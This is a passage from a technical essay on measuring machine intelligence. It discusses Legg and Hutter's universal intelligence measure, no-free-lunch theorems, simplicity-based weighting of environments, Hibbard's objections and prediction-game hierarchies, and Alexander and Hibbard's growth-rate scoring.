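Hibbard admits that the no-repeating-state condition may seem artificial, but argues that the physical universe satisfies it. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy (roughly, disorder) never falls, and irreversible processes increase it. If an irreversible process is always happening somewhere, the universe as a whole never returns to an earlier state.

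This conflicts slightly with Hibbard's view of the universe as a finite state machine, since any such machine that runs long enough must repeat a state. The conflict doesn't matter in practice, because Lloyd's 10^120 operations are far too few to use up 2^(10^90) states, and Hibbard's measure covers only a limited number of steps.

A more serious objection is that a reward rarely depends on the state of the whole universe. When two people play a second game of chess, the universe has changed since the first, but the board and the rules are the same, and a move that won before may well win again. Hibbard concedes that the part of the universe a person senses could in theory repeat exactly, though he says it doesn't in practice. Even if it never does, much of what changes may not affect the reward.

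The condition excludes no behaviour that a test of limited length could detect. Adding a step counter to a machine's state ensures that it never repeats a state, but doesn't change the observations and rewards an agent receives. For a machine with 10 states and a run of 100 steps, the new version needs at most 1,000 states. If H is large enough, every repeating environment therefore has a non-repeating equivalent in Hibbard's class.

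The four bandit tables correspond to the four tables, out of the sixteen, whose second state copies the first. The sensible policy still averages 0.625 on those four, but it averages about 0.458 on the other twelve, so its overall average is 0.5. The scores are equal partly because the condition adds these twelve tables, in which the rewards may change arbitrarily from one step to the next, and partly because the even weighting counts each of them as much as a table with stable rewards.

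Wolpert and Macready give a similar example of a world that changes by a fixed rule. Suppose every value moves one place along the list of candidates after each query. An algorithm that also moves one place keeps finding the value it started with, so its results differ from those of other algorithms. An agent that collected rewards in such a world could follow a high value and abandon a low one. When Wolpert and Macready average over every possible way for the function to change, the differences between algorithms disappear again, except on the first query.

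The second law is therefore a reply to the objection that real environments violate Hibbard's condition. It does not show that all agents would score the same in our world, because thermodynamics does not imply that rewards are as likely to be rearranged at each step as to stay the same. Hibbard does not claim that it does, and he uses the equal-score result as a reason to reject the even weighting in favour of his programming-language model.

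### What the past reveals about the future

Hibbard's explanation is that past behaviour provides no information about future behaviour in this distribution of environments. The pairing argument confirms this by showing that the machines consistent with any given history are evenly divided among the possible next rewards. The same argument works for observations. If rewards are 0 or 1, for example, then even after a thousand 1s in a row the next reward is as likely to be 0 as 1.

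His remedy, to favour environments whose past helps to predict their future, is necessary but not sufficient. If the non-repeating test includes only the four tables with a single 1 among their four entries, an agent that earns a 1 at the first step knows that the second reward will be 0, so the past is informative. But these tables form a closed set, and every policy averages 0.25 per step. The agent can predict its reward better than before, but it still has no reason to prefer one action to the other.

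Montañez, Hayase and colleagues (2019), in *The Futility of Bias-Free Learning and Search*, find a related limit in a framework that does allow repeated queries. They define an algorithm's bias towards a target as how much its chance of hitting the target, per query, exceeds that of uniform random sampling. An algorithm's biases sum to zero over all targets of a given size. The sum combines every target with the same distribution of information, so what the algorithm learns doesn't help it identify which target it faces. In the bandit, by contrast, the same table determines both the first and second rewards, and the sensible policy exploits this connection.

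A connection between past rewards and future actions can also favour the wrong policy. In four of the sixteen tables, the second state reverses every reward of the first, so an action worth 1 becomes worth 0 and vice versa. No state repeats, and the agent can infer from the first reward exactly what the same action will earn next. Across these four tables, the policy that keeps a rewarded action averages 0.375, and the one that drops it averages 0.625. Wolpert likewise warns that showing real problems to be unevenly distributed does not by itself establish which algorithm to use on them. Whoever replaces the even weighting has to decide whether success should usually be a reason to repeat an action, and that decision helps determine which agents rank as intelligent.

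## Whether no free lunch applies to measures weighted by simplicity

Someone has to choose the weights, and Legg and Hutter chose to base them on simplicity. They had already come across the claim that the no-free-lunch theorem makes any universal measure of intelligence impossible. They attribute it to Bruce Edmonds's chapter *The social embedding of intelligence* (2008), which they cite as a 2006 work. The chapter is mainly about the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Edmonds holds that a machine could pass a long version of the test only after becoming part of a human society.

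### Edmonds's objection and the reply

Edmonds and Gershenson (2012), in *Learning, Social Intelligence and the Turing Test*, set out the objection in more detail. They argue that computation is general, because one universal machine can run every program, but learning is not, because no learning algorithm is better than any other over all possible situations. An algorithm can outperform others only by using prior knowledge about the situations it will face, which suits it to some situations and not to others. Adding special cases, or a layer that learns how to learn, doesn't help, because a different and perhaps simpler algorithm will still be more effective in some situations. Since intelligence requires learning, they conclude that there is no general intelligence, only intelligences suited to particular goals and environments. Rats, for example, can be better than people at finding their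 way through mazes.

Much of this is compatible with Υ. AIXI is not the best agent in every environment either. A weighted average can still rank agents that each lose in some environments, just as a decathlon ranks athletes who each lose some events. Edmonds and Gershenson need the stronger claim that all agents have the same average, which holds only if the weighting is suitably even.

Υ does not use a uniform distribution over environments, so Legg and Hutter reply that neither the theorem nor its standard variants apply to it. But by Igel and Toussaint's condition, some non-uniform distributions also make all search algorithms perform equally well. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) makes the same point about classification, where one might expect any non-uniform distribution to favour some algorithm. Legg and Hutter therefore still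 need to argue that simplicity weights are non-uniform in a way that gives different agents different scores.

### Whether computable agents have a ceiling

Legg and Hutter conceded that a more general theorem might limit the scores of computable agents, though they knew of no such theorem. It could not limit all agents, because AIXI, which is uncomputable, reaches the maximum score. They added that if people scored above a limit on feasible machines, this would prove people have some incomputable element, perhaps consciousness.

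In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) had already proved a related limit for prediction. No single program can learn to predict every computable sequence of 0s and 1s, where learning means that it eventually stops making mistakes, because anyone can run the program and write down the opposite of each guess. Suppose a predictor first guesses 0 and then always guesses that the last digit will repeat. The sequence built against it is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and the predictor gets every digit wrong. A predictor that guesses at random does little better, since the sequence can always continue with the digit the predictor is less likely to guess.

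A program for this sequence needs only the predictor and an instruction to reverse its guesses, so the sequence is at most a constant number of bits more complex than the predictor. A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of about n or more, because otherwise the sequence built against it would be among those it should learn. Legg also shows that some predictors can learn all of these sequences with only slightly more than n bits. Simple predictors can still learn some very complex sequences. For example, one that always guesses 0 will learn any sequence that ends in an endless run of 0s, however complicated its beginning.

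This is a failure on particular sequences, whereas the no-free-lunch theorem is about averages. Under simplicity weights, such a failure may barely lower the predictor's average score. If a predictor and the sequence built against it each have a complexity of 1,000 bits, that sequence has a weight of only 2^(−1,000).

Leike and Hutter's later work rules out any ceiling on computable agents' scores that is lower than AIXI's score, at least with discounting. Computable policies can come as close as desired to any policy's score, so some lookup table would exceed any such ceiling. A similar argument works under Legg and Hutter's rule that total reward cannot exceed 1, if the number of possible percepts is finite. AIXI's expected total reward is finite, so AIXI earns nearly all of it within some finite number of steps, and a lookup table can copy its actions for those steps.

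Programs of up to n bits do have a ceiling, because there are finitely many of them and one must have the highest score. That score is below the maximum unless the best program matches AIXI. A person who scored above this ceiling would show only that no program of up to n bits does as well, which is not evidence of anything incomputable.

### Hibbard's open question

After proving that his even weighting gives every agent the same score, Hibbard asked whether a universal reference machine could bring all agents' scores under Υ within an arbitrarily small ε of one another. He started with a machine that gives equal weight to programs for all the non-repeating finite state machines with n states, and almost no weight to anything else.

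Hibbard saw an obstacle in the many state tables that describe the same behaviour. In a machine with ten states, relabelling the nine states other than the start can produce up to 362,880 tables that no agent could tell apart. Machines with states the agent never reaches have still more duplicates. His proof counts every table, but Υ counts each behaviour once, by its shortest program, so equal weights on the tables don't give the totals the proof needs. Hibbard noted that the problem would disappear if the measure summed over programs instead of behaviours.

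Taken literally, his question has an easy answer that he does not mention. Applying his Proposition 1 to the "heaven" environment, which always gives full reward, yields a machine on which every agent scores at least 0.5 and less than 0.5 + ε. But this machine equalises scores by making nearly all the reward independent of the agent's actions. A more interesting question is whether scores can be equal when the important environments respond to those actions.

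### How the indifference prior makes scores equal

Leike and Hutter's indifference prior provides such a machine for the version of Υ that sums over programs. Each program starts with m scrambling bits, which flip some of the agent's first m actions before those actions reach the ordinary program that follows.

With two steps and two actions, written 0 and 1, the ordinary program receives the following:

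| Scrambling bits | If the agent plays 0, 0 | If the agent plays 0, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 01 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 10 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 11 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

Each column contains all four possible sequences exactly once. The four sets of scrambling bits have equal weight, so the ordinary program in effect receives coin tosses whatever the agent plays. Learning from experience doesn't change this, because even if the first percept reveals the first scrambling bit, that bit carries no information about the second.

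The first m percepts therefore have the same probabilities under every policy. This is the only condition that Leike and Hutter's Theorem 6 requires for a lifetime of m steps. The proof also works with more than two actions if the machine shifts the actions cyclically instead of flipping them.

An agent on this machine may still be able to predict a great deal. If most of the heavily weighted environments show a blue sky at every step, the agent can learn to expect one. But it cannot influence what happens in the first m steps. Under Hibbard's even weighting, by contrast, the past does not help an agent predict its next reward.

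### Extending the result to Υ

Leike and Hutter state the theorem only for a finite lifetime and for the sum over programs. Three further results follow from their construction.

The same machine nearly equalises scores under any discounting with a finite sum. Policies can differ only in the rewards they earn after step m, so their scores differ by at most the share of the total weight on those rewards. With a discount factor γ, this share is γ^m. At γ = 0.95, m = 90 brings all agents' scores within 0.01 of one another, and m = 270 brings them within one millionth. The required m depends on the discounting, and at γ = 0.99, m = 90 could still leave a gap of up to 0.40. The argument also covers Hibbard's version of Υ, in which the weights on steps add up to 1, but not Legg and Hutter's undiscounted version, in which an environment can delay its whole reward until step m + 1.

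Hibbard's obstacle does not matter either. Suppose each environment counts once, weighted by the length of its shortest program. From any environment we can create 2^m versions, one for each way of flipping the first m actions. On the scrambling machine, changing the scrambling bits turns a program for one version into an equally long program for another, so all the versions have the same complexity and the same weight. Averaged over the versions, the original environment again receives uniformly random actions for the first m steps, so every policy earns the same in those steps. Some versions may behave identically, but each distinct behaviour then comes from the same number of flip patterns, so counting it once leaves the average unchanged. The answer to Hibbard's question is therefore yes for the measure he asked about, even when the environments respond to the agent.

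The derivation also shows that, when the score sums over programs, the score all the agents share is roughly what a random agent, which chooses its actions by coin toss, earned on the original machine. Suppose that on the original machine the random agent scored 0.43, AIXI 0.61 and "do nothing" 0.38. With γ = 0.95 and m = 90, all three would now score between 0.42 and 0.44. Leike and Hutter mention that it is natural to choose a symmetric prior on which the random agent scores 1/2. Every agent would then score about 1/2.

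When the weights are based on shortest programs, the common score may be different. Heaven ignores the agent's actions, so all its 2^m versions are the same environment, and Υ includes it only once. With m = 90, this reduces Heaven's weight by a factor of about 10^27. An environment that responds differently to every flip pattern keeps its share of the weight, divided among its 2^m versions.

A weighting based on program length can thus produce a no-free-lunch result even though it is far from uniform over environments. This refutes Legg and Hutter's reply as they worded it, but it does not prove Edmonds right, because the machine is contrived. Leike and Hutter call it unnatural because it has no program of m bits or fewer and has to be rebuilt when the agent's lifetime grows. In practice, Υ's usefulness depends on how much better one agent can do than another on an ordinary machine.

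### How large the free lunch is on an ordinary machine

No one has calculated this for Υ, but there are theorems about two simpler problems. Lattimore and Hutter study classification, in which a learner sees the correct labels of some items and guesses the rest. If there are two labels and every possible labelling is equally likely, every algorithm gets half of the unseen items wrong on average. They object that this assumption makes the training data worthless, since even after a thousand years of blue skies, a green sky tomorrow would be as likely as a blue one.

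Lattimore and Hutter replace the uniform weighting with weights based on program length, and prove that some algorithm then mislabels fewer than half of the unseen items when the number of items is large enough. If all the training labels are 1, the algorithm guesses 1 for every unseen item. The rule "label everything 1" keeps at least a fixed weight however many items there are, while the weight of each competing rule that agrees with the training data shrinks towards zero. Lattimore and Hutter call the result "extremely weak" because the proof gives only a slight advantage over guessing.

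They get a much better guarantee when the true labelling is simple. Their algorithm chooses the simplest labelling that fits the training data. If it sees a small share θ of n items, its error rate on the rest is at most about

2K / (nθ)

where K is the complexity of the true labelling, given the items. For a labelling of 1,000 bits, a million items and a tenth of them labelled, this is about 2 per cent, plus a small amount for constants of a few hundred bits. The algorithm is uncomputable, but ordinary compression programs can approximate it.

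The guarantee also depends on good training data. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, the items are the sixteen strings of four bits, and each string's label is its first bit. A learner that sees only the first eight strings, from 0000 to 0111, sees only the label 0. The simplest rule is then probably "always 0", which is wrong for every remaining string. If the training strings were chosen by coin toss, the learner would very probably find the correct rule.

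An agent in Υ learns only from the actions it takes, and nobody chooses good training data for it, so optimisation is a closer comparison. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) returns to Wolpert and Macready's problem of searching for the best candidate, but gives each function f a weight proportional to 2^(−K(f)).

Everitt and colleagues prove that a free lunch exists for a large enough set of candidates. Some functions are 1 at a single candidate and 0 everywhere else. If the 1 is at the first candidate, a short program describes the function however many candidates there are. If it is at an arbitrary place among a million candidates, the program may need about 20 bits to specify where. The two functions contain the same values but have different weights, which violates Igel and Toussaint's condition. Some algorithms therefore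 do better than others, and Everitt and colleagues prove that this remains true when performance is measured by the number of queries needed to find the maximum.

The same functions limit how much better any algorithm can do. Everitt and colleagues call them needle-in-a-haystack functions, because finding a 0 gives almost no information about where the 1 is. They are also simple. With a million candidates, describing a needle function takes about 20 bits plus a constant, while describing a typical function with values 0 and 1 takes about a million bits. If every needle position is equally likely, any algorithm needs 500,000.5 queries on average. If the simplicity weights give each needle function at least one thousandth of the probability it has under this even distribution, every algorithm, even an uncomputable one, needs at least about 500 queries on average. Ten times as many candidates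 would raise this minimum to about 5,000.

A second proof, for computable algorithms, resembles Legg's. A program can simulate the algorithm on every possible function and output one whose maximum the algorithm finds last. This worst function is only a constant number of bits more complex than the algorithm, so its weight does not shrink as the number of candidates grows. The expected number of queries therefore grows in proportion to the number of candidates.

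Everitt and colleagues warn against overstating these limits. For an algorithm of 100 bits, the constant in the second proof is of the order of 2^(−100), so the guaranteed minimum is negligible for any realistic problem. One algorithm may still be many times faster than another. The theorems establish that a function can be simple and still hard to optimise, so favouring simple functions is not enough to make search easy in general.

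The no-free-lunch limits do not carry over directly to Υ, because agents can raise their score on it by returning to something good. Suppose two environments have shortest programs of 10 bits each on some ordinary machine. One gives a reward of 1 for every move to the left, and the other gives 1 for every move to the right. An agent that always goes left has value 1 in the first and 0 in the second. With γ = 0.95, an agent that starts with left and switches after a reward of 0 has value 1 in the first and 0.95 in the second. Across these two environments, the second agent leads by about 0.0009 on Υ. Switching lowers the reward in other environments, and whether they cancel this lead depends on their program lengths.

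Some of Υ's environments resemble needle-in-a-haystack problems. An environment might give no reward until the agent enters a specific 20-bit password. If the possible passwords are equally complex, all orders of guessing that avoid repeats do equally well on average. An ordinary reference machine therefore assigns weight both to environments where intelligence helps and to environments where it hardly does, and no published theorem gives the proportions.

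### Which weighting is neutral

A measure of general intelligence would be easier to defend if its weights favoured no particular environments. Defenders of uniform weights and of simplicity weights can each argue, with some justification, that their weights meet this condition.

The usual argument for uniform weights is that someone who knows nothing about a problem has no reason to treat one function as more likely than another. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, reply that uniform weighting is a strong assumption about the world. Their example is a bowl of oatmeal that is either tasty or not on each of three mornings. There are eight possible histories and 128 rules for predicting each morning's bowl from the earlier ones. Every rule makes no errors in one history, one error in three, two errors in three and three errors in one. If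 the histories have equal weights, every rule is wrong half the time on average. But equal weights amount to assuming that a fair coin toss decides each morning's bowl, so that earlier bowls give no information about later ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe this as an explicit assumption that learning is impossible.

They report that Wolpert still holds the more sceptical reading. Cross-validation is a standard way of choosing the learning method that does best on data held back from training. Wolpert maintained in the 1990s, and again in 2021, that "anti-cross-validation", which picks the method that does worst on those data, is equally justified. He also judges learners only on examples they have not seen, which he treats as the counterpart of a search that never repeats a candidate. He does not claim that real problems are uniformly distributed, but he challenges anyone who prefers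 one method to defend some other distribution.

Everitt and colleagues try to meet the challenge by applying the uniform distribution to programs. They argue that if an unknown program generated the function, it is more natural to treat programs evenly than functions. Tossing a coin for each value of a function almost always gives a patternless function, whereas tossing a coin for each bit of a program favours functions with short programs. Both procedures treat something evenly, so evenness alone is no reason to prefer either. A uniform distribution also depends on how the possibilities are divided. Tomorrow's sky has probability 1/2 of being blue if the options are "blue" and "not blue", but 1/3 if they are "blue", "grey" and "green". Everitt and colleagues favour simplicity weights partly because they are less sensitive to such regrouping.

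*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* calls the assumption behind the no-free-lunch theorems "misguided". It argues that the theorems would make general learning futile, which contradicts our experience, and that Solomonoff's method needs the world to have some structure, but no particular kind. Lattimore and Hutter similarly admit that simplicity is a bias, but a universal one that favours no style of structured problem over another. Their claim is too strong if any universal machine is allowed, because Hibbard's machine favours a single environment and the indifference machine leaves agents with no useful structure in their first m steps.

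Simplicity weights also have an empirical justification. Goldblum and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases…*, point out that almost all possible data sets are incompressible but that such data are extremely uncommon in practice. They argue that real learning problems share a great deal of structure and that neural networks are biased towards it. Wolpert's theorem may therefore do little to restrict machine learning in practice. This is good evidence against using the uniform distribution to describe our world. But it supports simplicity weights because they fit our world, not because they are neutral. It also doesn't help choose between two ordinary universal machines that both make real data compressible but rank agents differently.

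Montañez and colleagues show how much a search depends on such a bias. Suppose a target makes up one thousandth of the possibilities, and an algorithm has no bias towards it across the available sources of information. Then at most 1 per cent of those sources can let the algorithm reach a success rate of 10 per cent per query. A higher proportion requires a bias towards the target.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that every rule that maps data directly to predictions must have a bias, but they deny that this leaves all methods equally unjustified. Many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a model that states the user's assumptions. Cross-validation is better than anti-cross-validation because learning theory guarantees that cross-validation does well relative to whatever model the user supplies. This guarantee doesn't require a general assumption that the world is friendly to learning.

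AIXI fits this description. Its model is the class of environments and their weights, and its optimality is guaranteed relative to those weights. Such a guarantee may be enough for designing an agent, since the user can supply assumptions suited to the task. But a measure meant to compare all agents on one scale has no user to supply such assumptions, so its weights need their own justification.

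## Whether simple environments should count most

Legg and Hutter justify their weights from the position of an agent that has to decide what to believe about its surroundings. Their justification doesn't require the weights to be neutral.

### The argument from Occam's razor

Legg and Hutter reason in four steps:

1. An agent does not know which environment it is in. It can only list the hypotheses (possible descriptions of the environment) that fit its observations so far.
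2. Many hypotheses usually fit, so the agent needs something besides the observations to choose among them.
3. Most people consider it rational and intelligent to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits, which is Occam's razor.
4. A test of intelligence should therefore reward agents, on average, for following Occam's razor. It will do so if simple environments have more weight.

A common type of IQ question illustrates the third step. When asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone answers 10, because the k-th number is 2k. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8, and its fifth value is 58. Both answers fit the four numbers, and test writers count 10 as correct because they too prefer the simpler rule.

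The fourth step includes "on average" because the intelligent choice sometimes fails. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each and asks "Yes or No?" A player who says yes gets the note, and a player who says no loses it. By the thirteenth round any sensible player is saying yes, but the questioner shoots anyone who says yes in that round. A player too dull to notice the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still call yes the more intelligent answer, given what the player knew. Weighting environments by simplicity also favors yes, because the same game without the shooting needs no special rule for round 13. If that rule takes 10 bits, the harmless game gets 1,024 times the weight.

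The argument does not show that each extra bit should halve the weight. If the environment that continues with 10 had only twice the weight of the one that continues with 58, an agent that answered 10 would already score higher than one that answered 58. Legg and Hutter chose halving because each bit of a program has two possible values and the resulting distribution has powerful properties in the theory of prediction.

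### Whether simple hypotheses are more likely to be true

The third step is the easiest to dispute. Dominitz and Manski (2025) are economists who study decisions made with missing data. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, they welcome the idea of judging decisions across a wide range of environments but reject the appeal to Occam's razor. They find the word "simplicity" vague and know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments or hypotheses are more likely to be true.

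The charge of vagueness is only partly fair. Legg and Hutter's definition of simplicity is exact once someone has chosen a universal machine, so only the choice of machine is vague. Dominitz and Manski also ask why scientists should settle on a single hypothesis when several fit the evidence. That is a good question about the advice they are discussing, which comes from the economist Milton Friedman, but it doesn't apply to Υ, which gives every environment a weight.

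Their doubt about the foundation is harder to answer, and their own field provides a good example. In the main US household survey, more than 40 per cent of reports on income are missing. One simple hypothesis is that people who don't answer earn the same as similar people who do, but they may earn more. Both hypotheses fit the data, and surveying more people with the same response rate will never show which is right. The fifth number in the sequence would reveal a wrong guess, but an agent that prefers the simple hypothesis about missing incomes could remain wrong forever. A test that gives most weight to the simple case would still reward it.

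Dominitz and Manski acknowledge that machine-learning researchers have defended simplicity on other grounds, such as better predictions outside the training data. They cite a 2025 paper by Sterkenburg that defends simplicity without assuming that the truth is simple. Such a defence may justify an agent's preference for simple hypotheses, but Legg and Hutter need a further argument because their weights also determine which environments the agent is tested in.

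Dominitz and Manski instead recommend decision theory, which starts with a set of possible environments and discards any action that another action matches everywhere and beats somewhere. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal over all computable environments, so this would discard no policy. Two well-known rules that need no weights don't help either. Maximin ranks policies by their worst result, which is 0 for every policy because the class includes "hell". Minimax regret ranks them by their largest shortfall from the best possible result, which is 1 for every deterministic policy because some environment gives no reward after the policy's first action and full reward after any other. Doing without weights may work when a decision-maker can narrow down the possibilities, but it gives no ranking of deterministic policies over a class this wide.

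### Complex environments and difficult ones

A complex environment is not necessarily a hard one, even though psychologists such as Linda Gottfredson describe general intelligence as the ability to deal with complexity. Legg and Hutter give the example of an environment with complicated relationships between actions and observations that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Its observations may be impossible for any agent to predict, but an agent that does nothing still gets a perfect result.

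Legg and Hutter call a problem difficult if its simplest good solution is complex. They weight environments by complexity rather than difficulty because Occam's razor applies to an agent's model of the whole environment, including the parts that don't affect reward.

A complex environment can be easy, but its complexity still limits how difficult it can be, at least with discounting. A program that contains a full description of the environment can work through the possible futures up to some horizon and pick a nearly optimal action. The simplest good solution is therefore at most a constant number of bits longer than the description of the environment. This means that very difficult environments must be complex, so Υ gives each of them a tiny weight.

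Hibbard objected in 2008 to giving simple environments the most weight. Occam's razor favours short programs when an agent is looking for one that explains its observations. In Υ, however, the programs are the environments that test the agent. Longer programs make harder tests, so arguably they should count for more. Hibbard also saw a reason to favour short programs, since coin tosses produce them more often and we may want to weight environments by how probable they are.

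The disagreement is partly about what the score should measure. If it measures the result to expect in an environment drawn from some distribution, the weights are probabilities, and a hard environment should count for little if it is rare. If it measures the hardest problem an agent can handle, the weights make little sense. High jumpers, for example, are ranked by the highest bar they clear, not by an average that gives the lowest bars the most weight.

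### How much weight the complex environments have

Under every weighting of an infinite class of environments, a finite number of them account for all but an arbitrarily small part of an agent's score. Hibbard also raised this as an objection. Since it applies to all such weightings, they should be judged by how many environments are in that finite group and how complex they are.

Alexander (2019) suggests in *Intelligence via ultrafilters* that an agent's performance in environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determines its score, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. An environment of 120 bits does have only about a millionth of the weight of one with 100 bits, but there are also far more environments of 120 bits. A standard counting theorem in algorithmic information theory implies that their greater number makes up for most of the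 lost weight.

According to the theorem, the number of objects with complexity at most k is 2^(k − K(k)), up to a constant factor, where K(k) is the complexity of the number k itself. There are at least this many because a program can begin with the shortest description of k and continue with k − K(k) arbitrary bits. The machine can compute from the description how many bits remain, so no such program is the beginning of another. Each program can set up a different environment, for example one that shows the arbitrary bits as observations. That gives 2^(k − K(k)) environments with complexity at most k plus a constant. The proof of the upper bound uses Kraft's inequality.

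Each environment of complexity k has weight 2^(−k), so the environments near that level have a combined weight of about

2^(k − K(k)) × 2^(−k) = 2^(−K(k))

K(k) is small because numbers are easy to describe. Writing one million takes about 20 bits, plus perhaps 10 to mark where the digits end. The environments with complexity near a million therefore have a combined weight of roughly 2^(−30) or more, up to a constant factor, although each one has a weight of only about 2^(−1,000,000).

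The total weight of the environments above a given level falls very slowly as the level rises. The series 1/(k (log₂ k)²) adds up to about 0.10 beyond k = 100, 0.05 beyond 10,000 and 0.03 beyond 100 million. The weight above each of these levels is at least a fixed fraction of the corresponding sum. No program can calculate, for every ε, a level above which the total weight is less than ε.

The size of the fixed fraction depends on the universal machine. Alexander's claim is true on Hibbard's machine built around one environment, which leaves less than 0.001 for all the others, but false on Leike and Hutter's indifference machine with m = 100, which has no programs of 100 bits or fewer. Alexander gives no calculation for an ordinary machine, and the slow decline is a good reason to doubt the figure.

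But complex environments can have a large share of the weight without being hard. The arbitrary bits in the construction may have no effect on rewards, or may affect them only at steps so late that discounting makes those rewards negligible. Many complex environments are simple ones with irrelevant detail added, and an agent will do about as well in them as in the simple ones. Alexander's broader complaint, that Υ favours agents that do well in simple environments, could therefore be right even if the figure of 100 is wrong.

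### Time to learn

Hibbard's version of Υ uses the same sequence of step weights in every environment, so even the best agents get little credit in environments where learning is slow. A lucky first move in a simple environment can add more to a score than skilful play in a very difficult one.

For example, suppose an environment has 1,024 possible actions, one of which is a password. The agent receives a reward of 1 at every step from the moment it enters the password, and 0 before that. If all passwords are equally likely and the discount factor is 0.95, even the best strategy, trying them one by one, has an average value of only about 0.02, so the measure barely distinguishes this strategy from doing nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9999, the strategy's average value is about 0.95.

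Legg and Hutter's undiscounted version is less open to this objection, because each environment has its own schedule of rewards, and some give most of their reward late. But the weight of those environments then depends on the universal machine. Hibbard considered counting rewards only from a later step, or only in the long run, but noted that a measure that ignores the early steps also ignores speed of learning, which is part of intelligence.

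### Scoring an agent by the hardest opponents it can predict

A high-jump style of measure needs an order of difficulty but no weights. Hibbard's 2011 paper *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* proposed one based on a prediction game. The agent is the predictor, and its environment is an opponent called the evader. In every round each side chooses 0 or 1, knowing only the choices from earlier rounds. The predictor wins the round if the two digits match; otherwise the evader wins. The predictor "learns to predict" an evader if it eventually reaches a round after which it always wins, however long that takes.

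Legg had proved that no program can learn to predict every computable sequence. In *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* (2008), Hibbard observed that this is entirely because some sequences take a very long time to compute. He proved that for any computable limit on running time, there is a predictor that eventually predicts every digit correctly against any evader that stays within the limit. In round n, this predictor runs all evader programs up to about n bits long for as many steps as the limit allows, and discards those that disagree with the digits it has seen. It then predicts the next digit of the first remaining program. Each wrong program can cause at most one error in the long run, and only finitely many come before the right one. Reversing all the predictor's outputs turns it into an evader that escapes every predictor within the same limit. The side with enough extra computing power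 to simulate all its possible opponents can therefore always win in the end.

Hibbard's 2011 measure uses a list of primitive recursive functions to turn this into a scale. A program can compute these functions using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before each loop starts. At level m, an evader's running time is limited to the largest value that any of the first m functions has reached so far. An agent's score is the highest level at which it learns to predict every evader.

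Any agent whose running time has a primitive recursive limit gets a finite score, because an evader can simulate the agent and output the opposite digit each time. The evader takes longer to run than the agent, but its running time still has a primitive recursive limit, so it belongs to some level of the hierarchy. For every level, some agent of this kind reaches it.

The second version uses finite state machines, and level m contains all evaders with at most m states. There are four evaders with one state. One always plays 0, one always plays 1, one repeats the agent's last digit, and one reverses it. An agent that always repeats the evader's last digit learns to predict the first three, but it loses every other round against the fourth. It therefore scores 0, as does an agent that always answers 0. Hibbard suggested that a later version might accept a success rate below 100 per cent.

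For any given level, some finite state agent can reach it, because the agent can list all the evaders at that level and cross off those that don't match what it has seen. For ten-state evaders, the list would have more than 10^26 entries. Hibbard's measure also includes the number of steps an agent needs to reach its level, so that faster learners rank higher among agents at the same level.

Every finite state agent also has a finite score, with an upper limit set by its number of states. If the agent has n states, an evader with 2n states can keep track of the agent's state and the evader's own last digit, work out the agent's next digit, and choose the other one. An agent with 100 states therefore cannot reach level 200.

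This answers the complaints about easy environments and early rewards, but someone still has to choose the scale. For the first version, Hibbard suggests starting the list of functions with the constants 1 to 100, followed by k, 2k, 3k and so on up to 100k. A list that started with k, k² and k³ would define different levels. The finite state version needs neither a list of functions nor a universal machine, but it measures difficulty by the number of states. An evader that plays 0 for a million rounds and 1 from then on needs about a million states, but the agent that repeats the evader's last digit makes only one mistake against it.

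### Measuring how fast running times grow

Alexander and Hibbard (2021), in *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate*, separate the 2011 proposal into two ideas. The first is to judge a predictor by how fast the running times of the evaders it can handle can grow. The second is to measure that growth with the numbered list of functions, which they describe as a somewhat arbitrary method. They also correct a small error by defining an evader's running time as the longest time over all possible predictions, since it may depend on the predictions the evader receives.

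One of their replacements is big-O notation, which computer scientists use to describe running times. A function is O(n²) if it eventually stays below some constant multiple of n². A predictor belongs to the class O(n²) if it learns to predict every evader whose running time is O(n²). A predictor in the class O(n³) is also in O(n²), so this classifies predictors rather than giving each one a single score. The classes also depend on the type of machine, because a task that takes about n steps on a Turing machine with two tapes can take about n² steps on a machine with one.

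To get a single score, Alexander and Hibbard use ordinals, which continue past the whole numbers with ω, ω + 1 and so on. A standard hierarchy matches each ordinal to a function. For example, it matches ω to n, ω + 1 to n + 1, ω² to n² and ω^ω to n^n. A predictor scores higher if it can handle evaders whose running times are limited only by functions further up the hierarchy.

They use unfamiliar numbers because real numbers are not enough. Suppose every function has a real number as its growth rate, faster growth always means a higher number, and there is no highest number. We can then pick functions f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on whose growth rates are above 0, 1, 2 and so on. The function f₀(n) + f₁(n) + … + f_n(n) eventually outgrows all of them, so its growth rate would have to exceed every whole number, which no real number does. *Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence calculations which suggest non-Archimedean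 intelligence* describes a similar problem in one version of Υ, where certain agents all score 0 although some outperform others.

Whoever builds the hierarchy must also choose a sequence of smaller ordinals that approaches ω, because ω has no immediate predecessor. The same is true of ω², ω^ω and many others. Alexander and Hibbard note that unusual sequences can change the hierarchy drastically. Each hierarchy also ends at some point, and all predictors beyond it get the same score, ∞.

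Even with the scale settled, no program can always determine which of two predictors scores higher on Hibbard's original measure. To prove this, Alexander and Hibbard take an arbitrary program M and build a predictor that answers 1 for as long as M runs and switches to a much better strategy if M ever halts. If M halts, this predictor outscores one that always answers 1, and otherwise the two score the same. A program that could always compare scores could therefore determine whether any given M halts, which no program can do.

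### Choosing environments to suit the agent

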